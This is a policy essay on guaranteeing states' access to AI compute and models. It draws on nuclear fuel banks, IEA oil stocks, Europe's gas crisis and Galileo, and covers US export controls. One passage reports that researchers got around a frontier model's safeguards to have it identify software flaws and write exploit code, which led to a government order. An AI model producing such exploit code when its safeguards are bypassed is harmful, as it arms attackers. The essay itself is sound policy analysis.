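| Who can use it | IAEA members denied fuel for political reasons while meeting their non-proliferation obligations | IAEA members with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, in compliance with it, that cannot get fuel in any other way |
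| Who decides | The IAEA's Director General, who then contracts with Russia | The IAEA's Director General, under rules the Board approved |
| Price to the user | Spot market price | Market price |
| Known withdrawals | None | None |

Russia pays all the costs of the Angarsk reserve, including storage and inspection, and would use the proceeds of any sale to refill it. The consultancy UX Consulting valued the reserve at $190 million, according to The Moscow Times, while the IAEA put it at $250 million in March 2010 and over $300 million when the reserve opened. The IAEA's Director General can order a release without a new Board vote. But the uranium remains in Russia, so Moscow could withhold it if it were willing to break its agreement.

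The fuel bank in Kazakhstan belongs to the IAEA, although a Kazakh company runs the warehouse. It began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered $50 million if others gave twice as much. The United States then gave $49 million, the European Union up to $25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each and Norway $5 million, according to AsiaNews (2015). The bank still partly depends on Kazakhstan's neighbours. Because the country is landlocked, the IAEA had to arrange for the uranium to cross Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*.

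Operators replace only a fifth to a third of a reactor's fuel each year, so the Kazakh stock, which is enough for one full core, could cover roughly three to five annual refuellings of one reactor. That could matter a great deal to a country with a single power station, but it would do little for one with twenty. The uranium must also be made into fuel assemblies, which usually fit only one type of reactor, so a government that could not find a willing fuel maker would still be unable to use it.

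Neither reserve would have solved the earlier disputes. The AEC stopped taking orders in 1974 because it had run out of capacity, and the Angarsk rules exclude disruptions with commercial or technical causes. India would not have qualified in 1980 because it refused comprehensive safeguards. Iran had no finished power reactor to fuel when France refused it uranium. By the time it finished one, around 2011, the IAEA had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Canada's embargo comes closest to a dispute that a reserve could have solved, but Japan and the Euratom countries had stocks and could look for other suppliers.

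The reserves also address a danger that was already fairly small. Neff and Jacoby estimated that most large nuclear states could keep their reactors running for three to six years after losing natural uranium, and for several years after losing enrichment. They thought the more serious problem was getting contracts for the next ten or twenty years on acceptable terms. A last-resort stock does not help with that, but competition did. By 2004 the world's enrichment plants could produce 50 million SWU a year while demand was about 38 million, and one Finnish power station had bought enrichment from three companies within two years.

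It is hard to judge the fuel reserves by the fact that nobody seems to have used them. Insurance can be worthwhile without a claim, and a supplier may be less tempted to cut off a customer that can get fuel elsewhere. But perhaps no supplier has wanted to cut off a state that would qualify to use the reserves. Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, told World Nuclear News that such a case was hard to imagine (*Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*).

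### Why many states distrusted the offers

Many developing states objected to guaranteed supply more over rights than over fuel. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state without a working plant. This would have divided NPT members into those that already had the technology and those that could never get it, although Article IV promised access without discrimination. Guarantees of supply appeared at about the same time, and many governments saw them as a softer way to reach the same result. Some also objected that a few countries would keep all the profits from enrichment.

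Their second complaint about the treaty was that they had given up nuclear weapons but the five nuclear powers had not disarmed. Now the same powers and their allies were asking for a further concession. The IAEA's experts concluded that a binding ban on national enrichment plants would change the NPT's bargain. States without weapons would probably accept the ban only if it applied to everyone and came with more disarmament.

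The 1970s also gave importing states practical reasons to doubt guarantees. Suppliers had changed the terms of existing agreements and had not always treated buyers equally. *US blackmail*, a 1978 Indian newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, complained that Washington had refused fuel for Tarapur but had just approved uranium for Euratom countries, which had also refused to renegotiate. A guarantee through the IAEA might not be much safer. As a sceptic pointed out in World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve*, a state refused by its suppliers would be asking the same governments for fuel again.

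These objections changed the result. The experts had expected states to give up enrichment in return for guaranteed supply, but states that use the IAEA fuel bank keep the right to build their own enrichment plants. That made the bank acceptable to more governments but weakened its original purpose.

### Why the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment

In 2008 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel, a restraint that others refused. It made this commitment binding in a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, and it also accepted the Additional Protocol. American officials came to call these terms the "Gold Standard", and the terms go further than US law requires, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

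The government presented the decision as a way to remove suspicion about its intentions. Iran was enriching uranium across the Gulf, and foreign companies and governments would be more willing to help build reactors in a country that had ruled out enrichment. In December 2009, the month the American agreement took effect, a South Korean group won the contract for four reactors.

The UAE also gave up very little. Its four reactors total about 5,600 megawatts, so by GAO's rule of thumb they would need about 560,000 SWU a year, roughly 1% of what the world's plants could produce in 2004. A national enrichment plant would have been expensive, and enrichment was easy to buy abroad. Iran and Brazil, by contrast, had already spent years on enrichment and would have had to abandon working plants.

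The agreement also gave the UAE some protection, because it can ask for the same terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state more favourable ones. Saudi Arabia and Jordan resisted similar restrictions in their own talks with Washington, so it was a real possibility that another state would get better terms.

The UAE relied mainly on the market for its nuclear fuel. In 2012 it signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers, including Urenco, the French company Areva and Russia's Tenex. Its $10 million contribution to the IAEA fuel bank helped fund a last resort in case all of them failed.

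## What oil and gas importers did, and how far guarantees can be copied for compute

Nuclear fuel guarantees depend on promises by the states that sell or store the fuel. In 1974, oil importers instead agreed to keep their own stocks and to help one another in a shortage, whether or not the sellers approved. An agreement among buyers requires less trust in the supplier, but its members have to pay for oil they may never use.

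### The oil importers' club

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which had supported Israel in that month's war. Oil companies rerouted their tankers and spread the shortage across all importers, so the two targets suffered little more than the others. But the price of oil roughly quadrupled, and governments competed to make private deals with the producers. In November 1974 sixteen industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) to avoid a repeat. It now has 32 members.

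Each member must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of its net imports in the previous year. A country with net imports of a million barrels a day must therefore hold at least 90 million barrels. The government can own the oil or require companies to hold it. Net exporters are exempt.

The founding agreement also contains a sharing rule. If the group loses 7% of its normal supply, every member must cut consumption by 7%, and members with more oil than their fair share must pass some on. If a single member loses more than 7%, it bears the first 7% itself and the others make up the rest. The IEA's staff determine whether a loss has reached the threshold, and sharing then begins unless the member governments vote to stop it, so a single government can't block it by delaying.

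The IEA has never used the sharing rule. Sweden asked for it in 1979, during the shortage after the Iranian revolution, but did not get it. Members have relied on joint releases instead. They agree on a total, and each government contributes part of it by selling public stocks, letting companies hold less than the usual minimum, or arranging extra production. The oil goes to whoever buys it, so a joint release lowers prices for everyone but reserves nothing for the country with the worst shortage.

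### The Hormuz crisis of 2026

The system faced its hardest test after war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March exports through the strait were below 10% of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). That day all IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from the 1.8 billion that they held or could order companies to sell. They had released 183 million in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026).

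Members pledged 426 million barrels, slightly more than the agreed total, with 172 million coming from the United States and 80 million from Japan, according to the IEA's list of contributions (IEA, 2026). Members in Asia and Oceania could start at once, while those in Europe and the Americas planned to begin at the end of March, according to an IEA update (IEA, 2026).

Even a large oil stockpile can replace only a small share of lost daily supply. IEA members had released about 330 million barrels by 15 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That is 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months. The war had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day of Middle Eastern production, according to MarineLink's *IEA Expects Gradual Hormuz Recovery, Oversupplied Market in 2027* (2026), so the release replaced only about a ninth of the loss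 at that level. Higher prices and lower consumption had to close much of the remaining gap.

The reserves also contained too little diesel. About 70% of the pledged oil was crude, but by October the worst shortage was of diesel, partly because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that members had agreed to release diesel first. A government planning a compute reserve could make a similar mistake by buying chips without the power, software or staff to run them.

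Before that agreement, President Trump had threatened to ban American diesel exports unless other rich countries put more fuel on the market. On 2 October the G7 promised to release up to 100 million barrels. Trump later said of the ban, "we were never going to do it", according to the Associated Press's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026). The United States, the largest contributor to the joint release, had used the other members' dependence on its refineries to put pressure on them.

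The club bought its members time. In March, 2 News' *Oil Prices* reported that oil was trading above $100 a barrel and that the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, said the release had restrained the rise, calling it a "buffer for now". In June, the United States and Iran agreed to end the war, but by August renewed fighting was draining inventories again, according to gCaptain's *IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories* (2026). Fitzgerald's *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (2026) reported that members still held roughly 1.1 billion barrels in October. Nobody knows how high prices would have gone without the release. The IEA thought resuming shipping through the strait mattered more than the release.

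### Europe replaces Russian gas

European countries had gas in storage in 2022, but their system for sharing it was less developed than the one oil importers had. Russia had supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. During 2022 it cut off one buyer after another, and deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany stopped at the end of August.

European buyers made up for most of the missing Russian gas within about eighteen months. They bought more from Norway, shipped in liquefied gas from the United States and elsewhere, and used less. Germany, which had no terminal for liquefied gas, opened its first in about ten months. By 2023 Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to around 15%.

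Europeans paid a great deal for this. The wholesale gas price briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, compared with roughly €20 in an ordinary year of the previous decade. EU governments set aside more than €600 billion to shield households and companies, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. European buyers also outbid poorer countries for cargoes, which worsened power cuts in Pakistan and Bangladesh. In Keohane and Nye's terms, Europe was very sensitive to the cut-off but less vulnerable than many had feared. It also came to depend on the United States, which soon supplied about half of its liquefied gas.

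Europe could adapt quickly because other sellers had gas and were free to sell it to the highest bidder. A state that lost access to American AI chips would find few comparable chips elsewhere. If American law forbade the sale, offering Nvidia a higher price would not help.

### Owning the oil without running the industry

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares states that depend on foreign computing power with oil producers rather than oil importers. Nvidia, cloud companies and model developers now sell governments "sovereign" data centres and models, and foreign oil companies in the Middle East used much the same language. Aramco, then American-owned, described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership and said it was helping to build the nation. In Iran, the British company that later became BP calculated the government's royalties with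 complicated formulas, which turned disputes about who should control the oil into disputes about how to calculate payments.

Producing countries eventually took ownership, and a 1962 United Nations resolution supported their claim to permanent sovereignty over natural resources. Many still needed foreign experts, because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery while engineering and research stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk when Nvidia trains a country's developers in its own tools. Nvidia's NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. Yew and colleagues recommend that governments measure whether a "sovereign AI" project teaches skills that work with any supplier's technology.

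They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came for a resource that the host country owned, whereas AI companies claim to be bringing one. This difference weakens the case for nationalisation, and so does the fact that a seized data centre would quickly become outdated. The warning about skills applies better to compute, because a ministry whose engineers know only one company's tools would struggle to run a replacement, however many chips it owned.

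### Why a compute reserve is different

Oil is used up as it is burned, so a 90-day stock with no other supply lasts 90 days, while installed chips keep working for years after a ban on new ones. But stored chips become outdated, whereas stored oil is worth as much after five years as when it went in. A government would therefore do better to run its reserve chips every day on research or other work that can wait, and switch them to essential services in an emergency.

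IEA members took eleven days from the start of the war to agree on an oil release, and the American and European oil took more than two weeks longer. Commercial stocks and tankers already at sea helped to cover the wait. Users of a model hosted by a foreign company have no such grace period. Their access can end within hours, as the American directive of June 2026 showed, so a hospital that relies on such a model needs a substitute that its staff have already installed and tested.

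Compute is also harder to substitute than oil. Refineries can usually adjust to different grades of crude, though the diesel shortage shows that even oil is not fully interchangeable. Software written for Nvidia's chips often needs reworking before it runs well on Huawei's or AMD's. Two models with the same benchmark scores may respond differently to the same instructions, so a tax office would have to repeat its tests before switching. But compute is easier to deliver than oil because it needs no tankers. A Finnish data centre with a suitable model and spare capacity could answer a Portuguese ministry's requests within seconds.

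The seller in AI is usually a private company that must obey its government, so a credible assurance also needs a commitment from that government. Even a government commitment may not satisfy the buyer. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China also invested in alternatives, and the combined cost ran to tens of billions of dollars.

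### Terms of a supply assurance

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate published criteria for restricting access, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies, and remedies. These terms would make a sudden withdrawal of access less likely, but a state also needs computing power to use while it pursues a remedy. The table shows one possible design that adds a reserve, alongside the oil importers' rules.

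| Term | IEA | Possible terms for compute and models |
|---|---|---|
| What members or suppliers promise | Stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and shared oil in a severe shortage | Capacity for a named list of essential services, with a model that has passed their tests |
| Trigger for emergency supply | Loss of 7% of normal supply for sharing; a joint decision for stock releases | Loss of access for 24 hours with no technical cause |
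| Who decides | IEA staff for sharing, unless members overrule them; governments for stock releases | Nobody in advance: the reserve opens automatically, and arbitrators review the case later |
| Where the reserve sits | Mostly on members' own territory | At home, or in a third state that the supplier's government cannot easily command |
| Penalty for breach | Mainly pressure from other members | Money that the supplier has already deposited with a third party |

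Defining what triggers the assurance is harder for compute than for oil, because a government may order a company to withdraw a model after someone finds a dangerous flaw in it, and restoring that model could do harm. The assurance should therefore promise a working service and let the supplier provide an older or more restricted model. Otherwise the supplier's government would probably insist on a safety exception wide enough to cover any political dispute.

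European gas companies have tested penalties for breach of contract. In 2024 arbitrators awarded the German company Uniper more than €13 billion for gas that Russia's Gazprom had failed to deliver, but Uniper did not expect to collect much of it. The Austrian company OMV won €230 million the same year. Because it was still buying Russian gas, it could recover the money by withholding payments, and Gazprom then stopped supplying it. A penalty is worth more if the buyer or a neutral party already holds the money, though collecting it may end the relationship.

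### Three places to keep a reserve

A state could reserve part of a foreign data centre. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes "digital embassies", facilities abroad in which the guest country's law governs its data and computing. After large cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia agreed in 2017 to keep copies of essential government records in Luxembourg. Bahrain has since passed a law that lets foreign customers of its data centres apply their own countries' law, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a similar one. The Forum recommends independent audits, a tested way to move out, and protection for the guest's capacity when demand surges in the host country.

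Such an agreement binds the host but not the supplier's government. If the guest state owned American chips in Luxembourg, it could keep running them after Washington banned further sales, but if it rented the same chips from an American cloud company, the service could stop as quickly as if the chips were in Virginia.

Keeping chips at home avoids exposure to a host country's politics but requires power, buildings and staff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running models costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3.

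The third option is to deposit a closed model's weights with a neutral custodian. Business customers already use a similar arrangement for ordinary software, where a third party hands over the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. But weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a thief who copied them could remove the model's safeguards. The company would also have to deposit each new version, and its government might forbid it to send the weights abroad.

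An example with invented numbers shows how long each option might last. Suppose a state's essential services need 600 H100s on the day it loses its foreign supply, about as many as a million public employees needed in the earlier example. Demand grows by 20% a year. The state has a reserve of 900 H100s, and 8% of those it cannot replace fail each year. If the chips are at home and already run an open-weight model, they meet the full need for t years, where

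900 × 0.92ᵗ = 600 × 1.2ᵗ, so t = ln 1.5 / ln(1.2/0.92) ≈ 1.5.

We assume that the host can still replace broken chips in the foreign data centre. We also assume that the deposited model needs twice as much compute per request as the open model, and that releasing and installing it takes 45 days.

| Reserve | Service resumes | Full need met for | Share of need met after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
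| 900 chips abroad, if the host and operator keep their promise | Same day | 2.2 years | 87% |
| 900 chips abroad, if they obey an order to stop | Never | No time | 0% |
| 900 chips at home with an open model | Same day | 1.5 years | 68% |
| Deposited weights and 900 chips at home | After 45 days | No time; about 73% at the start | 34% |
| Deposited weights without chips | Never | No time | 0% |

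The chips at home would not run out on a particular day, as an oil stock does. After eighteen months the government would have to start turning away some requests, and after three years it could still meet two-thirds of them. If its engineers got 20% more work from the same chips each year, that would offset the growth in demand, and full service would last almost five years. Without those gains, the government would need to start with about 2,180 chips to maintain full service for that long.

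The example shows how much work the reserve can do, but not how well. The open model would fall further behind the frontier each year unless the state could download newer ones. This would matter little for sorting tax forms but a lot for finding flaws in software. A deposited frontier model might be worth its extra compute for cyber defence. But open models are only about three to ten months behind on most tests, so for most public services a frontier model would bring only a small gain in return for the security risk of depositing its weights.

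Small states could share the cost of a reserve, as oil importers do, but they would have less reason to help one another. An oil shortage raises prices for every importer, so each importer benefits when the others release stocks. If the United States cut off one state's AI services, other customers might lose nothing and even get their chips sooner. Helping could also put them at risk, because most of their data centres use American chips and American export rules might forbid them to serve that state.

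The United States was a major oil importer in 1974 and led the effort to found the IEA. In AI it is the main supplier, so a similar group that included it would struggle to protect members from American restrictions. It would be easier to arrange a shared reserve for an interruption of chip production in Taiwan, because that would hurt American companies too.

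## Whether suppliers withhold access, and what happens when they do

The four answers to whether the ranking of states will last part ways over four disputed points.

| Disputed point | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does less compute mean lastingly weaker AI? | The ranking hardens | It fades as models and methods spread |
| Will suppliers use their control over access? | Dependence becomes hierarchy, and guarantees of supply are worth paying for | Dependence is mainly a commercial cost |
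| Can dependent states build substitutes? | A cut-off hurts them only for a while | Foreign companies keep control, as dependency theorists expect |
| Can dependent states bargain? | They can get better terms or enforceable guarantees | They take the terms on offer |

On the first point, the evidence so far favours the view that the ranking will fade. Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to ten months on most tests, though a state with few chips can run only a few copies of them. On the second point, the record is short and nearly all of it is American.

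### Quotas for most of the world

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies could keep buying advanced chips, about 120 countries faced a cap, and adversaries such as China and Russia could buy none.

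The cap limited total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That many chips would need more than nine months to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington.

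The tiers divided existing alliances. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier. The other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier, as were Switzerland and Israel.

The rule also put the weights of AI models under export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of the number used to train Grok 4, and exempted open-weight models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains. A control on weights can stop a company from putting a copy of its model in a foreign data centre, but under this rule foreign customers could still have used the model over the internet.

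Exporters had 120 days before they had to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Industry and allied governments had protested. Most of the rule formally remained law until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although many accounts date its repeal to the May 2025 announcement.

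### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

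Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide got it back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to international partners. American defenders therefore regained the stronger model before most defenders in allied countries did.

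The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them.

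Anthropic later tested that claim on several models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a supplier that Washington doesn't control. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and a share of its compute for testing.

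Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were still in court over it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out one developer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Whatever the motive, a dispute between the American government and an American company cut off customers in every country, though those countries had done nothing to provoke it.

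### Remote use as an export

Export law traditionally applies when a foreigner receives something, such as a machine, a copy of a program or technical information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that a customer's use of software over the internet was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. But the June letter treated use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

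The department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. It had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. In the June letter, it cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and another to keep items away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Concern about foreign spies could justify limits on a hacking tool but is a weak reason to cut off a Canadian office worker.

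Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been controlling. The model's weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but hardly any customers. Answers that help someone attack a computer could count as controlled technology. A ban on all use of the model is harder to defend, because the government would have to show that the safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed.

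The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The rule on foreigners inside the United States was older, but a former Biden official told ChinaTalk that the previous administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from it to spare American businesses.

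### How allies reacted

Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the order a wake-up call and described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, accepted that the United States had real security concerns. But she objected that Europe kept building on technology that a foreign government could turn off overnight, as quoted in Techstrong.it's *Sovereignty backlash follows US calls to block Mythos access in Europe*.

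Cyber defenders had the most to lose. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders instead. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that American and European security teams still trusted one another after years of joint work, but that allied governments had begun discussing what to do if they could no longer rely on access to the best models.

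The practical damage was probably small for most users. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* pointed out that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do most of the same work. It also predicted that Washington would soon relent, because the order kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the models they were developing. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the episode showed that allies were sensitive to a cut-off but gave little evidence of how vulnerable they were, since an order against one developer leaves customers free to switch to another. A year-long order covering all American developers would test their vulnerability much more severely.

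The June order also contained no demands on foreign governments, and only Anthropic gave anything up. The order proved that Washington could interrupt access within hours, which is a necessary part of hierarchy. Chip licences provide better evidence of suppliers using access to change what dependent states did.

### G42 and the price of a licence

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates, partly because it feared the chips would end up helping China. This was a problem for G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, which used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology firms. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, including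 a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 two months later and took a seat on its board, under security terms that both governments backed. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The United States never had to cut G42 off, because G42's need for licences it did not yet have gave Washington enough leverage.

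Dropping Huawei was riskier than the Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium, because they could easily buy enrichment abroad, whereas G42 gave up its main alternative to American suppliers. That makes it harder to refuse further conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski count limits on cooperation with China among the concessions the Emirates made for their partnership with the United States. The country's leaders may still have thought they were giving up little, since Huawei could not have sold them comparable chips in such numbers.

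### New conditions for old chips

In November 2026 the United States imposed conditions on many more companies at once. Chinese firms had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, which let them train models on hardware they could not legally import. BIS (2026) said a new rule would stop them from using these rentals to get around the limits on shipments. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the administration published the rule for inspection on 16 November, as President Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping in China.

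Under the rule, sellers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The rule also applies to chips that foreigners already own. A Malaysian company that bought its chips lawfully needs American permission to rent that much computing power to a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future supplies. India faced the same kind of demand in 1978, when the US Congress attached new terms to nuclear fuel that Washington had already agreed to sell.

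The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian firm must therefore apply to equip a data centre in its own country, while Microsoft would only need its supplier to file reports to do the same there. This gives governments a reason to prefer American owners, but these owners are also the most exposed to further orders from Washington. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) discusses how the rule could affect the region's booming data-centre industry.

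Singapore responded mildly. Its ministries said they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). The government also defended the country's reputation as a trusted place to do business, said it did not condone companies that used Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and opened talks with American officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

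The same rule repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The US government thus has detailed published rules for chips, but for closed models its precedent is a private letter. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Customers could have planned around a published quota, even one they disliked, but they have much less to go on when each new letter can set the rule.

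### What holds a supplier back

A cut-off can cost a developer future sales as well as present ones. Suppose customers in one country spend $1 billion a year on its models. A 19-day cut-off, as long as the one in June, would cost the developer about $52 million. If customers who account for a tenth of that spending then left for five years, it would lose another $500 million. The fear of losing customers should therefore restrain a developer far more than the immediate loss does.

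However, the developer bears these losses, while the government decides whether to withhold access. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that American developers also depend on foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue, but they take the June order as proof that officials can override commercial interests. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American industry. Commercial pressure did not prevent the ban but may help explain why it was so short.

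Withholding access also works less well when customers can go elsewhere. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued in April that smuggling, weak enforcement and better algorithms had already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It suggested that governments could control access to running models as well. The US government did so in June, and the German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did. Most of the reaction that month consisted of speeches and statements, though, which do not show that customers are leaving. Customers usually leave when contracts expire, so the full cost to American companies may take years to appear.

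These restraints are strongest against a long, general denial of access to allies, which would be expensive and would push those allies towards Chinese models. They do little to prevent short interruptions. They do even less to prevent licence conditions, because a customer that accepts the terms keeps paying.

### Whether China would behave differently

China has used export controls in much the same way. In 2010 its shipments of rare earths to Japan stalled during a dispute over islands. These metals are used in magnets and electronics. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. In 2020 it also restricted exports of the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave it a say in any sale of the company.

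Most of the law needed to restrict access to AI models is also in place. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could control who receives a finished model by adding a few provisions to rules it published in 2023, whereas Washington had to assemble its own system in a month. AEI's *Beijing wants to lock down AI. Washington should open it up* predicts that China will become more restrictive.

At present, though, China has less to withhold. Its developers publish many of their best models, and Beijing cannot recall a model that a foreign government has already downloaded. Huawei makes too few chips for other countries to depend on them as they depend on Nvidia's. As the challenger, China also gains from looking like the more reliable supplier. That incentive would weaken if Chinese companies took the lead and foreign governments relied on services hosted in China. A dependent state that switched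 from American to Chinese suppliers would no longer be subject to orders from Washington, but its safety would depend more on China's current market position than on any difference in how the two governments treat exports.

### Galileo as a test of mere possibility

Satellite navigation shows how allies respond when a supplier could deny them a service but has not. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing GPS was enough to make Europeans build their own system, Galileo, and its history partly supports this view.

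When the European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, the United States was still degrading the civilian GPS signal, which could be wrong by up to 100 metres. President Clinton ended that practice in May 2000, so Europeans could have dropped the project if they had only wanted a better signal. In December 2001 the Pentagon urged NATO allies to reconsider because Galileo might interfere with military GPS, but European transport ministers approved it in March 2002. By then GPS was free and no longer degraded, and the United States had never cut it off in Europe.

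European governments wanted Galileo partly because they feared being denied access to GPS, but they also wanted contracts for their space companies, a system under civilian control, and better coverage in the far north. Several hesitated over the cost. A plan for private companies to pay much of it collapsed in 2007, and EU taxpayers took over the funding. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, nearly eighteen years after it was proposed, and had cost about €10 billion by 2020.

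Britain later faced a similar choice and decided not to build its own system. After it voted to leave the EU, the EU said Britain would lose access to Galileo's encrypted signal for government users, though Britain had helped pay for the system. In 2018 the British government began planning a system of its own, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan two years later. British forces could still use the encrypted American signal, and the remaining risk did not justify the expense for one medium-sized country. Canada and Australia never built a global system either. The possibility of losing access seems to lead states to build their own system when they form a group large enough to share the cost and have an industry that wants the work.

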